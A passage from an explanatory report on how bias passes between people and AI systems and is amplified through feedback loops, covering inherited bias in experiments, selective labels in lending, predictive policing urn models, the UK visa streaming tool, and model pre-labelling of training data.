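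| Experiment | What participants heard | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 198 people online | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 243 people online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
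| | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Every informed group made fewer errors than the matching uninformed group, but several of the differences could be due to chance. The students who heard "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed students only in the later part of the assisted phase, and not after the AI was removed. The 198-person experiment provides the clearest evidence that the warning helped, because warned participants did significantly better across the whole task.

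In the largest experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group's 24% was significantly different from the 6% in the group that never had an AI, while the warned group's 15% was not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, but the direct test of that is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly. The researchers also found no evidence that warnings changed how people classified the ambiguous samples.

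An accurate idea of the AI's error rate was not enough to protect people from its mistakes. The uninformed students estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but they followed its mistakes most often. People who know a system's error rate still don't know which cases it gets wrong, and here all the errors were on one kind of sample. A more specific warning might work better, if the organisation knew where its system was biased. Warnings about bias can also make people less likely to trust a fair model, according to research by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute cite.

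### Learning from advice that people reject

People may pick up a pattern from an AI even when they mostly refuse its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions made clear that colds were very common and dengue very rare. Each participant used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, a fault known as class imbalance. The researchers chose the patients so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

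Participants gave an initial diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced tool but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. Participants using the unbalanced tool seem to have noticed that it kept suggesting dengue and to have discounted even its good advice. Yet their initial diagnoses drifted towards dengue as the trials went on. With the balanced tool, initial diagnoses of dengue became less common over time, which was a correction because the disease was supposed to be rare.

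The drift is weaker evidence than the results on faces and tissue samples. Von Felten and colleagues added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, and describe it as exploratory. Each participant gave 240 answers, but the statistical model had no terms for individual participants, which can make a chance pattern look significant. The cases shown with the unbalanced tool also included more dengue, so participants may partly have learned something true about those patients.

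### A search for inherited bias among forecasters

If people learn biases from AI in laboratories, the same biases might show up in judgements made elsewhere. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) looked for them on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, and did not find them. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's forecast before the launch with its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and asked three language models to forecast the same questions.

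The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20), but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth as events unfolded. Once Spiro controlled for how each question turned out, the models' estimated effect on the crowd was 0.023 and not significant. At that size, a model forecast 20 points above the crowd's would have raised the crowd's by about half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of half a point to a rise of about one and a half points.

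This result rules out a large early effect on these forecasters, but not a modest one. If the true pull were 0.023, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. Timing is a bigger limitation, because the second forecast could come only two months after ChatGPT appeared, and Spiro generated the model forecasts in 2025 with later systems that nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The data also did not show which forecasters had used AI.

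Spiro also compared the crowd's pattern of errors with the models' across five subjects, including health and technology. The crowd's pattern already resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, people had overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models. Five subjects are too few for a firm conclusion, but the patterns are probably similar because the models learned from what people had written. A resemblance between staff and their AI is therefore poor evidence that the staff learned from the AI, unless somebody measured their judgements before they started using it.

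Spiro suspects that AI may instead maintain shared biases by confirming them. Something similar happened in the experiment with faces. Participants who would later see the network's answers first worked alone. They began with a slight bias towards "more sad", but lost it after the first block of trials. The bias returned and grew larger once they started seeing the network's answers.

### How long an inherited bias might last

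No participant in these experiments was tested without AI days or weeks after using it. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, the unassisted phase was part of the same task as the assisted one, although they describe the influence they found as long-term. Participants in their later online experiments finished the whole experiment in about 14 minutes. Glickman and Sharot say researchers still need to find out whether the effect lasts.

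How long a bias learned from AI lasts probably depends on what people have learned. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender bias, summarises earlier research in which examples that contradict a stereotype briefly shifted people's implicit biases but rarely changed them meaningfully. In that research, weaker beliefs responded more readily to credible new evidence. By that account, seeing generated photographs for a few seconds may have little lasting effect on whom people picture as a financial manager. A belief about an unfamiliar kind of tissue sample might be easy to acquire and just as easy to correct once someone supplies the right answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

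The effect could be stronger or weaker at work than in these experiments. A recruiter may see more scores in a month than any participant saw in total, but also has years of experience and colleagues who may disagree. The participants were mostly students and paid volunteers with no experience of the task. The closest evidence from professional life is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, and the researchers believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out its criteria. The clinicians learned from the AI, but did not necessarily learn a bias.

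Even a bias that fades quickly could matter while the system stays in use. Suppose a recruiter has learned from an AI to mark down applicants with career breaks by 8 points, and this penalty halves with every week away from the AI. After four weeks, only half a point is left. But recruiters who see new scores every morning never have those four weeks, and their biased decisions go into the firm's records each day. To find out how fast such a bias fades, researchers would have to measure recruiters' judgements before a system arrives, let them use it for months, and test them again at intervals after taking it away.

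## How past decisions distort the data for the next model

Even an unbiased recruiter would leave the engineering firm with misleading records, because the firm has performance ratings only for the people it hired. If a developer trains the next model on those ratings, the model can have a bias that nobody held, and collecting more ratings of people the firm hired will not remove it.

### A lender that never finds out

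Suppose a lender wants at least 90% of its borrowers to repay, and estimates the repayment rate separately for two groups. In both groups, 94% of people would actually repay. The lender starts by making 20 trial loans to each group. One borrower in group A defaults, so the lender estimates a repayment rate of 95% and keeps lending to that group. Three borrowers in group B default, so the lender estimates a rate of 85% and stops lending to group B.

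Five years later, the lender has made 5,000 loans to group A and knows that group's repayment rate to within a percentage point. Its estimate for group B is still 85%, because that estimate is based on the same 20 loans.

This lender's estimate was wrong because of bad luck, not prejudice or faulty arithmetic. Such luck is not very unusual. When the true default rate is 6%, three or more borrowers out of 20 will default about 11.5% of the time. With 100 trial loans, the chance of estimating a repayment rate below 90% falls to about 4%. Lenders get few early applications from a small minority, so that group runs a greater risk of exclusion than a large group that repays equally well.

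Further lending corrects the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If a group's true repayment rate were 80% and the first 20 loans happened to go well, the lender would keep lending, and defaults would soon bring the estimate down. Because estimates that are too low can persist, the average estimate across many lenders ends up too low. This is bias in both senses: a systematic error and an unjustified difference between groups.

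Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail, where a court has to release a defendant to learn whether they would return for the hearing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) reviewed the literature and found the same problem in other fields, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

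### What the missing outcomes hide

Selective labels make some errors easier to find than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a graduate student for a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. When the model rejected an applicant the officers had approved, D'Amour could check its decision because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. D'Amour could not do this for applicants whom only the model would approve, because they had never received loans. If there were 100 such applicants, the records would be consistent with any number of defaults among them, from 0 to 100.

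The two kinds of error also hurt different people. A bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mostly costs the applicant.

Lenders want to know whether an applicant would repay, but a model trained on such records also has a narrower target: it estimates whether an applicant would repay given that a loan officer had already met that person and decided to lend. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) sets out this distinction. The difference can bias the model for or against a group. If the engineering firm's managers hired people with career breaks only when they were outstanding at interview, the few such people on the payroll would have excellent ratings. A model trained on those ratings, with no record of the interviews, might favour applicants with career breaks.

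Retraining does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which the system accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them have good outcomes. Each retraining then sets the weight on that feature to the highest value the model allows, because the accepted cases contain no evidence against it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way round the problem, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because their outcomes are known. They use the model to pick the riskiest of these for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with the number among those the stricter judge released. This works if the judges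 hear similar cases, but it cannot test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. It also cannot help with people whom everybody rejects. Decision-makers can learn about them only by deliberately accepting a few, which is called exploration.

### An urn model of police patrols

The lender gets no new evidence about group B. The problem is subtler for police departments, which get some evidence about every district they visit but more about the districts they visit most. Predictive policing systems use past records to suggest where officers should go, and crimes officers discover there can become new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this feedback using a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory.

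In a hypothetical town with two districts and one officer, an urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore the chance that the next patrol goes to A.

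Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, perhaps because officers used to prefer district A, and a patrol has the same chance λ of discovering a crime in either district.

Chance of adding a red ball: 0.6 × λ
Chance of adding a black ball: 0.4 × λ

Each new ball is red with probability 0.6, whatever the value of λ. On average the urn goes from 6 red balls in 10 to 6.6 in 11, which is still 60%. The same holds at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60%, although the right share is 50%. In the recurrence from the start of this report, this is the case where g is 1 and s is 0, so the old bias carries over in full and nothing adds to it.

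An individual town will drift away from that average. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With six red balls and four black, about a quarter of towns would end up sending most patrols to B. With 600 red and 400 black, about 95% of towns would end up sending between 57% and 63% of patrols to A. A long history of uneven policing is therefore harder to undo than a short one with the same proportions. If the officer instead chose a district at random each day, the records would eventually show that the districts are equal.

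### When one district has more crime

Now let a patrol discover a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want each district to get patrols in proportion to its crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. If x is B's current share, the chance that the next ball is black is:

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1−x))

At x = 0.5 this is 52.4%, the right answer. But once B's share has reached 52.4%, the chance that the next ball is black is 54.8%, so the share keeps rising. The formula gives a number larger than x for every share between 0 and 1, so the urn cannot settle until B has all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share goes to 100% with probability 1. This happens because B's higher crime rate is counted twice, first through more discoveries per visit and again through the extra visits that those records bring.

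The proof concerns where the urn ends up and not how long it takes, which matters a great deal in practice. The two colours grow like savings accounts with different interest rates. If the urn starts with five balls of each colour, and chance is left aside, the numbers follow this rule:

black/5 = (red/5)^(B's rate / A's rate)

With crime rates of 10% and 20%, B reaches 90% of patrols after about 440 discoveries, but with rates of 10% and 11%, it takes roughly 170 billion. So the basic model gives little reason to worry about a small difference in crime rates, at least within anyone's lifetime. Real systems may shift patrols faster because many discard old records. In the basic urn, each new ball counts for less as the total grows, but discarding old records keeps new discoveries from losing influence in this way.

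### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to throw some discoveries away. When the officer discovers a crime in one district, the department records it only with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If x is again B's share, and the crime rates are λA and λB, the chances of adding a ball on a given day become:

Red: (1−x) × λA × x
Black: x × λB × (1−x)

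Both contain the factor x(1−x), which cancels in their ratio. New balls therefore arrive in the ratio λA to λB, however unevenly the officer divides the days, and the urn approaches that ratio in the long run. With rates of 10% for A and 11% for B, B's share settles at 52.4%.

An example with equal crime rates shows why this works. Over 1,000 days, an officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times, and discovers a crime on 10% of visits to each, or 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10% of the crimes from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

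This method discards 82 of the 100 discoveries. A department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from districts that officers visit more often, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Neither method works for a district that officers never visit. The lender had the same problem with group B, because it made no new loans to that group and so had no new data to weight.

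### Why calls from residents only help so much

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can report a burglary whether or not an officer was nearby. These reports arrive from both districts every day and bring the records closer to the true rates. Officers' own discoveries still come only from the district with the patrol, so they continue to push the records away from those rates.

The balance between the two is easy to calculate. Take crime rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, and give reports and discoveries half the weight each. On an average day, with B's share of patrols at x, the records grow by:

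District B: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20x
District A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10(1−x)

The share stops changing when B's part of this growth equals x. That condition simplifies to x² + 2x − 2 = 0, which gives x = 0.732. B ends up with 73.2% of patrols when it should get 66.7%. This error is much smaller than the one from using discoveries alone, which would give B 100% of patrols. The table shows the same model's results for other crime rates.

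| Crime rates in A and B | B's correct share | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports, equal weight | Discoveries only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | Starting share, on average | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% | 66.7% |

Reports remove nearly all of the error when the districts are similar, but leave more of it when the districts differ, which is when a department has the most to gain from a prediction.

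All of these figures are based on the assumption that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in one district distrust the police and seldom call, the reports are biased, and correcting for patrols cannot fix that.

### A simulation in Oakland

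Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It predicts crime in each square of a city grid for the following day, using only the times and places of recorded crimes.

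To judge the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police data. They built a synthetic population of invented residents who matched Oakland's census data, and used a national health survey to estimate how likely each was to use illegal drugs. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

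Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose places for extra policing on every day of 2011. It picked the areas that already appeared most often in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. This first result involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. The algorithm reproduced a bias that was in its data from the start.

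A second simulation of the same year modelled the feedback by adding 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. Compared with the first run, predicted crime in the targeted places rose further and further above predicted crime elsewhere. Some increase was almost inevitable, since the algorithm predicts crime from recent crime records. The simulation shows that nothing in the algorithm counteracts the feedback, but the 20% was an assumption, so the result isn't evidence of how much more crime officers in Oakland would have found.

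Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home, where the study's synthetic population placed them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong. This is a fair defence of the feedback mechanism but a weaker defence of the figure of twice the rate, which comes from drug enforcement in one city. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

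Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data to test their correction. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with the area that had the second most (379). Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In an urn model updated only with incidents that police discovered, it eventually received all of them. Adding residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it. The correction brought the share close to 56.7%.

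They then applied the same filter to the records going into PredPol's algorithm, without altering the algorithm itself. In 300 simulated years without the filter, the patrol shares varied wildly from run to run, but with it they fluctuated around the right value.

### A trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used evidence from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map marking 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether each day's map came from an algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The table gives each group's share of arrests in the whole division.

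| Division | Who chose the boxes | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| | Algorithm | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| | Algorithm | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| | Algorithm | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

The small differences between the shares are not statistically significant. However, only about 3% of arrests on the analysts' days and about 6% on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, so even a strong effect there would barely have changed a division's totals.

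Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm, rather than the analysts, chose the boxes. In Southwest, they rose from 102 to 208, and the share of arrests that were of Black people rose from 70% to 76%. A test across the three divisions found no significant change in the ethnic mix of arrests, but it could have missed a moderate change because there were few arrests. Foothill's boxes, for example, had two arrests of Black people on the analysts' days. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in Foothill, so the extra arrests seem to reflect better predictions of where crime would occur.

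Random assignment makes this good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's, but much weaker evidence about feedback. Both kinds of day occurred in the same divisions and added to the same crime records, so a feedback loop that built up over the months would have affected the algorithm and the analysts alike, and the comparison would have missed it. The comparison also does not show whether the analysts' maps were fair to begin with. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased, only that the algorithm did not change the mix. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

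The Los Angeles system had less scope for a feedback loop in any case, because it predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars using crimes mostly reported by victims, and did not use arrests. In the urn model, this is equivalent to giving crimes discovered by police almost no weight, which produces almost no runaway feedback. The trial and the Oakland simulation therefore do not contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues think pessimism may be warranted if a department bases its predictions on arrests, or on offences that officers have discretion to pursue. The Markup notes that this research came from PredPol's founders. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* adds that several of the researchers behind an earlier paper on the Los Angeles field trials had a financial stake in the company.

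### Refusals as evidence in UK visa decisions

In policing, officers at least have to find a crime before it enters the records. The feedback loop is shorter when a government department also counts its own past decisions as evidence. In 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly on the applicant's nationality. The rating determined how closely officials examined each application. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that nationalities on a "suspect" list automatically got a red rating, and that a nationality could be listed if it was associated with many "adverse events". These included refused visa applications, as well as events such as overstaying or working illegally.

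An invented example shows how this can keep a country on the list. Suppose the ministry lists any nationality with a refusal rate above 30%, and officials refuse 50% of red applications and 10% of the rest. A listed nationality then has a refusal rate of 50% and stays on the list, while an unlisted one with equally honest applicants has a rate of 10% and stays off. The difference that first separated the two countries, perhaps one bad year, can disappear without changing either country's status. A simple rule and periodic updates are enough to create this loop, even without machine learning.

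About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit group that campaigns on technology, challenged the tool in court. They argued that a red rating produced confirmation bias, because officials who expected a problem gave more weight to evidence against the applicant. Officials also had to justify approving a red application to a more senior officer, so following the rating was easier, as with Kentucky's bail recommendations. But the success rates alone cannot show that the ratings influenced decisions, because an accurate tool would also produce a large gap if red applications really were weaker.

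The charity's legal case had two main grounds, according to its barristers' account, Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The charity alleged direct race discrimination, because the tool took nationality into account, and irrationality, because refusals helped to justify the list that led to more refusals.

Before the case reached a hearing, the Home Office agreed to suspend the tool from 7 August 2020, leave nationality out of the interim process, and consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign. It denied that the tool was discriminatory and told the BBC (*Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*) that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people". The tool's rules clearly allowed a feedback loop, but because the case was never heard, no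 court examined how often refusals had in fact kept a nationality on the list.

Nationality soon returned to the process. Neal (2023), the official inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. The ministry now chooses them by the number of people who go on to claim asylum, or by refusal rates under particular immigration rules. Past refusals can still influence future ones through the second criterion, but in a more limited way.

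Neal found that the new system appeared to comply with equality law and did not treat applications as complex because of nationality alone. It combined nationality with other details in "risk profiles". One profile was based on about 6% of matching applicants having claimed asylum after receiving a visa. That evidence at least came from what applicants did after the decision, not from the decision itself. But 13 profiles were overdue for review, and people can keep facing scrutiny under an unreviewed profile after the evidence for it has gone out of date.

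Better evidence would have to come from what visa holders do, and the Home Office knows little about that. *An inspection of overstayers*, which the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration carried out between March and October 2025, found that when a visa has expired and there is no record of departure, the Home Office cannot say with confidence whether the person has left. The inspectorate recommended that enforcement staff report every confirmed case of overstaying to the teams that decide on visas. Those teams could then learn which of their approvals had been mistakes, but they would still learn nothing about mistaken refusals.

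## How accepted AI suggestions become training labels

Loans, patrols and visa refusals produce training data as a by-product. Developers also pay people to create it by labelling documents or images, and a model often makes the first attempt. In pre-labelling, or pre-annotation, the model proposes a label, a person accepts or corrects it, and the developer stores the result as human-labelled data. Beck, Eckman and colleagues point out in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) that this can cut labelling time from weeks to days.

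Suppose the engineering firm wants a model that marks whether an applicant has relevant experience. An existing model labels 1,000 old CVs and gets 100 wrong, always because it overlooks part-time work. A reviewer corrects 40 of these labels, accepts the other 60 and makes no new mistakes. The reviewed data still contain 60 errors of the same kind, from which the next model can learn to overlook part-time work.

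The firm also tests the old model against the reviewed labels. Its outputs match 960 of them, so the firm reports an accuracy of 96%, when the true figure is 90%. If the reviewer had caught no errors, the reported accuracy would have been 100%.

Earlier research that Beck and colleagues cite found that errors in pre-labelled data are more systematic than the mistakes people make when labelling without suggestions, and so less likely to average out.

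### How far suggestions move the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

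| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | .47 | .79 |
| Excerpts with the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the rise from .47 to .79 came entirely from changes in the labels of the people checking them. Labellers also agreed with each other more because they had all seen the same suggestions, although developers often treat such agreement as a sign of quality. The suggestions did not save time, but an extra question about their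 helpfulness may explain part of the delay.

Choosing themes is a matter of judgement, so the unassisted labels were not necessarily better. Some suggestions may have included themes that people had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled the characteristics of speakers in several languages, a model correctly identified a vegetarian from an Italian remark that human labellers had missed. But even if suggestions improve the labels, developers cannot use those labels to fairly test the model that made the suggestions.

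A fairer test judges answers against the grades of experts who have not seen the model's output. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. The model had learned from labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. Measured against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays independently and found 23 of them too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, measured against the panel's grades, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

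Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain X-rays. On those, seeing the AI's answer led students to switch to the collection's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The students had moved towards the collection's way of settling borderline cases, which may or may not be right. Baltay and colleagues found no evidence that the model and the collection shared a particular kind of error. The three experts often disagreed about the exact grade, so their answers were an independent but uncertain standard.

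### Which errors reviewers miss

Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States to test what makes people overlook a wrong AI suggestion. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew the right answers.

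The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

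Participants who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, whether wrong or correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who only had to say "incorrect", but the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore see no harm in the extra work. The next model could still be worse, because every wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepts adds one of the old model's errors to the training data. Beck and colleagues recommend having different people review suggestions and correct them, so that nobody avoids work by accepting a suggestion.

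Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference to later answers. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024), financial incentives also did not improve the decisions people made with a model's recommendations.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about their attitudes at least a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the half of survey-takers who viewed AI more favourably. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain it. They warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when checking their own systems.

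Detection depended most on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of conceptual errors, which they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to spot. If a model made 100 errors of each kind, reviewers with these catch rates would miss 18, 23 and 69 of them, so conceptual errors would rise from a third of the total to almost two thirds. At the engineering firm, a reviewer would probably notice a CV filed under the wrong name more readily than a mistaken idea of what counts as relevant experience.

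The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these errors people would have made on their own. The counting rules were difficult, and people may have accepted wrong figures because they did not know the correct ones.

Review can also improve the data from one round to the next. Sühr found that people often did better than the model whose predictions they saw. The engineering firm's reviewer raised the share of correct labels from 90% to 94%. A model trained on those labels might be more accurate overall but still overlook part-time work.

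### A limit on amplification

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) proves an upper limit on how far a bias can grow when each model learns partly from its predecessor's labels. A developer trains the first model on human labels only. Before each later model, the developer adds m new examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model, then retrains on the whole dataset. Amplification is the difference between the model's bias and the bias of the original human labels, so it excludes any prejudice the human labellers already had.

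The proof assumes that the learning method is "uniformly faithful". That means the model's average bias stays within some margin δ of the bias in its training data, whatever the labels are. The margin must also not grow as the dataset does. Amplification can then never exceed:

((m+k)/m) × δ

A simplified version of the argument explains the limit above. After many rounds, the model's labels make up a share k/(m+k) of the data. If the model's excess bias is b, the data have an excess bias of k/(m+k) × b, and the next model can add at most δ. In the worst case, the bias follows the earlier recurrence b(t+1) = g·b(t) + s, with g = k/(m+k) and s = δ, and its resting level, s/(1−g), is that limit. The bias cannot grow indefinitely because new human labels keep g below 1.

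Amplification is limited to 2δ when there are equal numbers of human and model labels (k = m), and to 10δ when there are nine model labels for every human one (k = 9m). If δ is 2 percentage points, these limits are 4 and 20 points.

Pre-labelling undermines the assumption that the m human labels are independent of the model. Suppose that reviewers copy the model's suggestion in a share a of those cases and judge the rest as they would have done alone. Only (1−a)m labels are then independent, and the limit becomes:

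((m+k)/((1−a)m)) × δ

| Share of "human" labels that reviewers copied | Limit when k = m | Limit when k = 9m |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2δ | 10δ |
| 50% | 4δ | 20δ |
| 69% | 6.5δ | 32δ |
| 90% | 20δ | 100δ |

Participants in the emissions experiment missed 69% of the conceptual errors. The 69% row corresponds to this result if they missed the errors because they relied on the suggestions. If reviewers copy every label, the theorem sets no limit.

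The developer would find it hard to tell which row applies, because an accepted suggestion looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer checked it. A developer who counts every accepted suggestion as a human label would calculate a limit of 2δ when the real limit might be ten times higher. Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this kind of interactive use.

The labellers in *WhoSaidIt* made their own judgement before seeing the model's, so the developer has a record of each person's initial judgement and can use it to estimate a. Answering first may not keep later judgements independent, because people in the experiments with faces always answered first and still picked up a network's bias.

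### Ambiguous cases and the gender experiment

The most accurate model can still distort the proportions in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate strategy is to label everyone a nurse, which is right 67% of the time. If the developer then doubles the dataset by adding photographs the model has labelled, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. The network that exaggerated people's bias about sad faces did much the same thing.

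A model that labelled a random two thirds of the women as nurses would keep the share of women labelled as nurses at 67%, but only about 56% of its labels would be correct. Avoiding amplification can therefore reduce accuracy when cases are ambiguous.

Taori and Hashimoto studied gender bias using photographs labelled with the activity and the people taking part. They selected activities that the dataset associated with women, for which 70% of the human labels were female. The first model, trained only on human labels, predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities associated with men, the predictions shifted towards "male".

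Most of the bias came from the first model, which added 20 points before any feedback. The feedback added another five to seven points, although there was little room left below 100%. The theorem set no useful limit here because, with δ at about 20 points, even the smaller limit of 2δ would allow 110% of predictions to be female.

The same process did little harm when the first model was nearly faithful. In an experiment with pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs, the model supplied 80% of the new labels, but the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds. The model became more accurate overall because it had more data, so a developer might reasonably have accepted the small increase in bias.

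### When models write the examples too

Language models can now produce whole training examples as well as labels. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), researchers trained a series of image generators, each on pictures from the one before, and a series of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. In one experiment with celebrity photographs, combining the two series reduced accuracy by 15% and eliminated the minority group from the data. Choosing each training batch to represent all groups lessened the damage.

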